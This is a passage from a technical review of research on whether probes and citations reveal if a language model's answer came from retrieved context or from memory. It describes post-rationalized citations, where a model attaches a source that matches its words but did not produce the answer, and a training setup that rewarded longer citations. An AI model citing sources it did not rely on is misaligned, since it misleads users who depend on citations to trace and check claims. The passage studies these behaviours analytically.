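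The fourth score, pathway alignment, is harder to interpret. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it was higher for correct citations. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was lower for correct citations with one of three classifiers and higher with the other two. The paper explains the lower alignment by suggesting that larger models use the two routes for different information. But the researchers had reduced thousands of measurements to one feature per score, and the direction seems to depend on which feature they chose. The samples were also small, with 93 incorrect citations from one model and 107 from the other.

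FACTUM's best AUROC as a detector was 0.737. In the same test, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty reached 0.671 and ReDeEP's scores reached 0.536. About two thirds of the citations that FACTUM flagged in that test were correct citations.

### A probe for the source of an answer

A *probe* is a classifier, usually a simple one, that takes activations as its input. Most are linear. They multiply the hidden state $h$ by learned weights $w$, add a constant $b$, and convert the result into a probability:

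$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model used it. For example, a probe could probably read Dana's hire year from the activations of a model that just copies the nearest leave figure, because that model has still processed the token "2022".

To train a probe that separates memory from context, researchers need answers whose source they already know. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, produced about 25,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They did this without contradicting the models' knowledge:

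1. Take a Wikipedia passage and pick a name in it, such as King Henry III in a passage about the Battle of Evesham.
2. Use three different prompts to test whether the model can produce the name without the passage.
3. If it can, remove the name from the passage, so that the model has to recall it. Label the example "memory".
4. If it can't, leave the name in and remove a different one. Label the example "context".
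5. Add the start of a sentence that calls for the name, let the model finish it, and record the activations.

The probe uses a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers, with most of the weight on the models' middle and upper-middle layers. On passages from articles outside the training set, its F1 score was 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name.

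The probe also did well on two other question sets. One had passages containing answers that the models couldn't give from memory, and the probe labeled 92% to nearly 100% of the models' responses "context". The other had no passages, and the probe labeled 96% to nearly 100% of the responses "memory". On their own, these results prove little, because a probe that only detected whether the prompt contained a passage would have done just as well.

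Brink and colleagues therefore ran several checks:

| Check | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the text of the passages alone | F1 of 0.65–0.68 | The wording gives away some of the labels, but not enough to explain the probe's scores |
| Pair a question the model can answer with an irrelevant passage | 92% labelled "memory" | The probe doesn't just detect a passage |
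| Put the correct answer into an unrelated passage | 72% accuracy | Seeing the answer in the prompt misleads the probe fairly often |
| Give a relevant passage for a fact the model already knows | 87% labelled "context" | The probe doesn't just detect familiar facts |

A probe with an extra layer fell to 54% in the third check. It had done slightly better than the linear probe on the original data, so the extra capacity seems to have gone into learning shortcuts.

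The last check matters most for retrieval because both the passage and the model's memory contain the answer. Nobody knows which source the model actually used, so the 87% has more than one possible explanation. Models may usually rely on the passage when both sources are available, which would fit how often Qwen2.5-7B followed edited passages. But the probe may only have learned to detect whether a relevant passage contains the answer, since the name was always in the passage for "context" training examples and always missing for "memory" ones. Such a probe would choose "context" here even if the model had answered from memory.

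There is some evidence that the probe tracks a real difference in behaviour. When a model had an irrelevant passage but could answer from memory, errors were up to 70% more common if the probe predicted "context". When the model needed the passage, errors were about 30% more common if the probe predicted "memory".

Even a perfect version of this probe would resolve only part of the question about Dana, because applying the rule and copying the nearest figure both use the context and should get the same label. The training data also leaves out numbers, so it contains no answers like "20".

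### Reading the answer with a different model

All these methods need the activations of the model that wrote the answer. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) removed this requirement in *Grounding Probes*. They gave the context, question and finished answer to a separate open-weight model, the *observer*, and trained a linear probe on the observer's activations. The probe averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at a middle layer.

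Trained on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses, the probe had a test-set AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 across four observers. When the researchers asked the same observers directly whether part of the response was unsupported, the AUROC was 0.418 to 0.728. They used one untuned prompt, so better prompting might narrow the gap. Averaging the probe's score with LettuceDetect's gave an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.864 for LettuceDetect alone.

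One probe works for responses from many models, including closed ones such as GPT-4. Leaving a model's responses out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02. Response length explains little of the result, since comparing only responses of similar length reduced the AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881. Transfer to another dataset worked better for question answering (AUROC 0.837 to 0.943) than for summaries (0.643 to 0.704).

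However, a Grounding Probe can measure only support. Its score is a function of the question $x$, the context $c$ and the answer $y$:

$$s = g(x, c, y)$$

The answer "Dana gets 20 days" therefore receives the same score whether the model applied the handbook's rule or recalled a common allowance. No improvement to the observer could change this, because it reads the same text in both cases.

ReDeEP also processes finished responses, but if the model rereads its own response after the original prompt, it computes essentially the same activations as when it wrote it. The scores could therefore reflect how the model produced the response. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, ran a revealing test of this. They used ReDeEP with Llama 2 models on responses from six models instead of only each model's own:

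| Model that ReDeEP inspects | AUROC on its own responses | AUROC on responses from all six models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.747 | 0.737 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.798 | 0.727 |

Llama's memory can't have influenced what GPT-4 wrote, yet ReDeEP's scores still detected errors. Much of what they measure must therefore be how well a response fits the context, as with the Grounding Probe. The larger drop for the 13B model could mean that some of its signal reflects the writing process. Both drops may be underestimates, because the six models have very different error rates, which makes their pooled responses easier to rank. For the strongest Grounding Probe, pooling raised the AUROC from an average of 0.857 per model to 0.894.

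### The missing labels

A probe is limited by its labels, and none of these studies has labels for the most common case in retrieval, where the passage and the model's memory both contain the answer. Fakepedia's labels come from conflicts between the passage and the model's memory. Brink and colleagues criticise this approach because it confuses where an answer came from with how a model resolves a contradiction, and their own labels avoid conflict by making one source unavailable. The RAGTruth and FACTUM labels mark whether a source supports the answer.

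Interventions could supply better labels. For a different problem, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies hidden states from runs where a model reasons step by step into runs where it answers directly. It records whether each copy recovers the answer and trains a probe to predict that outcome from the hidden state alone. For retrieval, one could copy states from a run with an edited handbook and record whether the answer follows the edit. The labels would reflect how a state affects the answer, although the edited fact could still conflict with the model's memory.

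Probes can also respond to the subject of a question. When Brink and colleagues tested their probe on conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory, its F1 score for Mistral 7B was 0.84 on geography but 0.37 on companies and their products, a subject almost absent from the probe's training data. A probe that works on Wikipedia passages may therefore fail on a company handbook. To find out, an evaluator would need to test it on answers about similar documents that are known to come from the context or from the model's memory.

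Results don't always carry over between models either. Monea and colleagues found similar patterns in GPT2-XL and Llama 2, but in the original LLaMA the effects were spread over many more tokens, whether or not the answer was grounded. Each model needs its own probe, and each new version may too. This isn't expensive for small models. Brink and colleagues estimate that it takes about ten hours on one graphics processor, and adding a third model cost them $2.33 in data-generation fees. Long documents can be a bigger obstacle for ReDeEP, which stores every attention weight. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, 14% to 22% of the test responses needed more memory than a 95-gigabyte processor had.

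These studies examined the activations of models with at most 14 billion parameters. Companies don't release the activations of their commercial models, so only their staff can run such tests on them. An outside evaluator could give the same prompts to an open-weight model, but its activations would show only how that model used the context.

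## Do citations show where the answer came from?

People who use a commercial assistant can't inspect its activations, but they often get citations with its answers. If Dana sees "20 days [1]" and source 1 is the handbook, she will probably assume the model got the number from the handbook. She can use the citation to check the claim, but it may not show where the model got the number. That depends partly on when the system chose the citation.

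### After, with or before the answer

Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for documents that support it. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, puts 18% of the methods that use external evidence in this group. These citations can't show where the answer came from, because the model had not seen the documents when it wrote the answer. Other systems give the model the documents first but add the citations afterward, by matching documents to the finished text. Wallat and colleagues call both designs unfaithful by construction. Both make it easy to produce an answer first and then attach a citation that fits it, which is called *post-rationalization*.

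Citations added after an answer is written can still be useful. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares them with citations that the model writes along with its answer. On one set of open-ended questions, the best post-hoc method included 75% of the reference citations, compared with 37% for its generation-time counterpart. On a fact-checking dataset, citations written with the answer were more accurate (94% against 75%) but covered far fewer of the references (27% against 74%). Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law. That is reasonable for readers who want to check claims, but all the measures test whether citations are correct, so the comparison can't show which design better reflects where an answer came from.

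Writing the citations along with the answer sounds more honest, but the model still produces one token at a time, and the citation usually follows the statement. *SelfCite* writes out the order. If $r_i$ is a statement and $e_i$ its citation, the model draws

$$r_i \sim p(\cdot \mid x, c, r_1, e_1, \dots, r_{i-1}, e_{i-1})$$

$$e_i \sim p(\cdot \mid x, c, r_1, e_1, \dots, r_{i-1}, e_{i-1}, r_i)$$

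The model chooses $e_i$ after it has written "20 days", so it can cite any passage that matches those words, whether or not that passage led to them. The four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested gave citations for 89% to 100% of claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages.

In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) choose the citations before writing the answer. Their system copies relevant excerpts from the documents, groups them by planned sentence, then writes each sentence from its group and cites that group. When they tested this with Google's Gemini on questions that need long answers, an entailment classifier classified 79% of the sentences as supported by their citations, compared with 50% when Gemini cited whole documents as it wrote. On summaries of several articles, however, the method scored 80%, compared with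 89% when Gemini cited as it wrote.

Choosing the source first reduces the opportunity for post-rationalization but doesn't eliminate it. A model that learned in training that 20 days is a common allowance could select the handbook's second sentence because it contains that number. The model can also draw on its training when it writes its own sentence.

### Planting words in another passage

One of the conditions that Wallat and colleagues set for a faithful citation is that adding irrelevant text shouldn't change it. They tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained for retrieval. The experiment has four steps:

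1. Ask a question with five Wikipedia passages in the prompt. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2.
2. Copy the cited words from the answer and append them to another passage. In this example, a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address now ended with "Carl Weathers".
3. Ask the question again with the altered passage in the prompt.
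4. Check whether the model now cites the altered passage for those words.

In this case it did, along with passages 1 and 2. The researchers planted words in three kinds of passage:

| Passage that received the words | Answers tested | Original words reappeared | Altered passage cited for them | Share of answers where the words reappeared (%) | Share of all answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
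| From a random other question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12 | 9 |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57 | 39 |
| Cited before for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55 | 35 |

The fifth column gives the published percentages. They exclude answers where the original words didn't reappear, because those answers have no matching citation to compare.

Command R+ cited a planted passage 57% of the time under the most favourable conditions. Both the 2024 preprint and the version published in 2025 conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That overstates the result, because the 57% doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

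The test also can't show that an answer came from memory. The model may well have read the actor's name in passage 1 and then cited every passage that contained it. So the experiment shows that Command R+ will cite a passage because it contains the right words. A model that post-rationalizes would do this, but so could a model that took its answer from a good source and cited carelessly.

The planted words may also have turned some passages into real evidence. If a retrieved passage describes Apollo Creed without naming the actor, adding "Carl Weathers" comes close to answering the question. To check, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the altered passage. The model produced the original words in 14% to 21% of cases, about a third to a half as often as when it had only the passages it originally cited. They conclude that most altered passages didn't contain the claim. That is probably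 right, but the model produced the words less than half the time even with the originally cited passages, so the check can't show how many altered passages did contain the claim.

### What happens when nothing is planted

A citation of an altered passage is evidence about the planted words only if the model wouldn't have cited the passage without them. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and added this control. They ran the same prompts without the planted words and subtracted the results:

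$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cited} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cited} \mid \text{nothing planted})$$

For two of the three kinds of passage, they could work out the control from the design:

- When the words go into a passage the model had not cited, removing them restores the original prompt. The software always picks the most probable token, so the model repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for the claim. The control rate is zero by construction.
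- When the words go into a passage the model had already cited for another sentence, the control depends on what the evaluator counts. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the control rate is 100%, because the researchers chose the passage for being cited.

When the researchers planted words in passages of the second kind, the model cited those passages somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases. That is 10 to 21 percentage points below the control, so the high raw rate reflects how the researchers sampled the passages, not rampant post-rationalization. When they counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the attributable rate was 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues had also looked at citations for the specific words, so their 55% doesn't seem to have this flaw.

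The control for random passages required new runs. Without planted words, the models cited the random passage for the claim in only 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%).

Khan and Bhuyan treat uncited passages from the same search as their main test, since real systems face that situation constantly. The first column of figures below gives the attributable rates for Qwen2.5-7B. The other columns are for search agents built on it:

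| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Search-R1 (%) | ReSearch (%) | R-Search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Google searches) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (information-seeking questions) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (questions about web passages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The rates for Qwen2.5-7B are far below the 57% for Command R+, and the citation format may explain much of the gap. Command R+ cited about three passages per statement, so it could add the altered one and keep the others. Qwen2.5-7B had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so it could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original choice. Every model had lower rates on RAGTruth, where the passages come from the web instead of Wikipedia and the answers are longer, but the experiment can't show whether either difference is the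 reason.

### Is the moved citation wrong?

Khan and Bhuyan concede that the model may be following its prompt rather than post-rationalizing when it cites the passage. The prompt restricts answers to what the passages contain, and after planting, this passage does contain the words of the claim. They have not checked by hand how often each explanation applies.

The researchers' own example shows the difficulty. Qwen2.5-7B correctly stated that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of the Batman television episode *Christmas with the Joker*, and the model cited the summary instead. This was a poor choice, because the Ledger article was still in the prompt and named the film. But a passage about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" does hint at the answer.

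The problem can be worse with short claims, because the method plants four consecutive words, chosen for their length. If the answer were "Dana gets 20 days", those four words would be the whole claim, and a page about parking would then state her allowance. Planting "Permits last 20 days" there would be a better test. That sentence has the right number but isn't about leave, so only a model that matches words would cite it for Dana's answer.

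### Does training for correct answers help?

The three search agents were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns to favour those that earn a reward. Their reward depended mainly on whether the final answer matched a reference answer. None of the agents had a significantly lower rate than the original model on any dataset, and the only significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was 3.0 points worse.

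This isn't surprising, because the agent earns its reward for a correct answer whichever passage it cites. The samples were large enough to reliably detect a change of about seven points, so training probably didn't halve the rate on NQ or HAGRID, but it could have had a smaller effect.

The agents had learned to run their own searches, but Khan and Bhuyan gave them five fixed passages so that every model had the same evidence. The agents' citations might improve when they choose their own sources. Search-R1 also declined to answer 42% of the NQ questions, compared with 30% for the original model, so the two models' rates come from somewhat different questions.

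Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a penalty to the reward whenever a citation follows planted words. The penalty would target the behaviour directly, but with the current choice of planted words it would also penalise some defensible citations.

Benchmarks may give developers little reason to reward citations. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a research agent with one reward for citations and another for the quality of its reports. When the researchers switched off the citation reward halfway through training, the agent averaged 61.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 60.6 when they left it on.

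### How one model decides to cite

*How Do LLMs Cite?* used activation patching to look for what makes Llama-3.1-8B cite a document. The model answered simple factual questions, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. At the end of each answer, the researchers measured how strongly the model favoured an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop. They then copied activations between the runs to see which ones changed this preference.

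One important step links a name in the document to the same name in the question. With the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the model's first layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and later layers pass the result to "Uganda" in the question. Patching the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's wording is identical in both runs. This activation seems to mark the question's subject as something the document mentions.

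Many components in the middle layers then contribute. Corrupting a single attention head in these layers removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring any one component typically brought back only 10% to 30%. This suggests that several conditions must hold before the model cites.

The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive influences on its citing the document. One would expect it to be if the model had cited the document because it took the answer from there. The paper concludes that a separate process, running in parallel with finding the answer, may determine whether the model cites. The model could then recall "Kampala" from memory and cite the document because both the document and the question mention Uganda.

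The conclusion is tentative because the researchers didn't trace how the model found the answer, so they can't tell how much the two processes overlap. Their documents also make it hard to distinguish matching names from checking for support. The relevant document named the subject and answered the question, while the irrelevant one stated an unrelated fact in the same form. A document such as "The currency of Uganda is the shilling" would help distinguish the two, because it names the subject without supporting the answer.

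If a model did rely on names, it would do badly when the evidence is spread over several sentences. For Dana's question, it might cite the sentence with her hire date and leave out the leave rule, which doesn't mention her. Llama-3.1-8B had similar trouble on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents. It cited exactly the required documents in only 0.1% of its answers. Making the components identified earlier 20% stronger raised this to 2.4%, though some near misses failed only because of their format.

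### Rewarding citations that make a difference

*SelfCite* trains a model to cite the passages that its statements depend on. It uses a combined reward for necessity and sufficiency, which compares the cited sentences with the rest of the context.

The software first samples ten alternative citations for each of the model's statements and keeps the citation with the highest reward, leaving the statements unchanged. A second stage trains the model on pairs of responses to about 2,000 questions. Both responses in a pair contain the same statements, and the model learns to prefer the one with better citations.

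The preferred citations in these pairs were slightly longer, so training on the pairs directly taught the model simply to make its citations longer. The average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens, and the F1 score on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. The researchers therefore added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until the lengths matched. With this correction, the score rose to 71.5.

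On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents, the two stages together raised the average citation F1 from 73.8 to 79.1. Answer accuracy hardly changed, at 69.6 before training and 69.8 after. Anthropic's commercial citation service reached a citation F1 of 81.3 in early 2025 with a much larger model.

These scores measure support, because GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences backed each statement. *SelfCite* has therefore been shown to improve only support, even though its reward is based on dependence. No one has tested whether the trained model's citations better show where its claims came from. When Abbas and colleagues used the two halves of the reward to detect claims the model made from memory, neither worked well.

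The reward also has a weakness with remembered claims. Wallat and colleagues argue that an honest system should leave such claims uncited or name the model's memory as the source. Suppose the handbook is the only document in the prompt, and a model gives "20" a probability of 0.95 with it and 0.94 without it. (These numbers are invented.) Then the rewards are

$$\text{cite the handbook: } \ln\frac{0.95}{0.94} \approx +0.01, \qquad \text{cite nothing: } \ln\frac{0.94}{0.95} \approx -0.01$$

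The format allows the model to cite nothing, but citing the handbook still gets a slightly higher reward, even though the model hardly needed it. Citing nothing gets the higher reward only if the documents make the statement less likely. To teach a model to leave remembered claims uncited, the reward would have to favor citing a passage only when it makes the statement more likely by some minimum amount.
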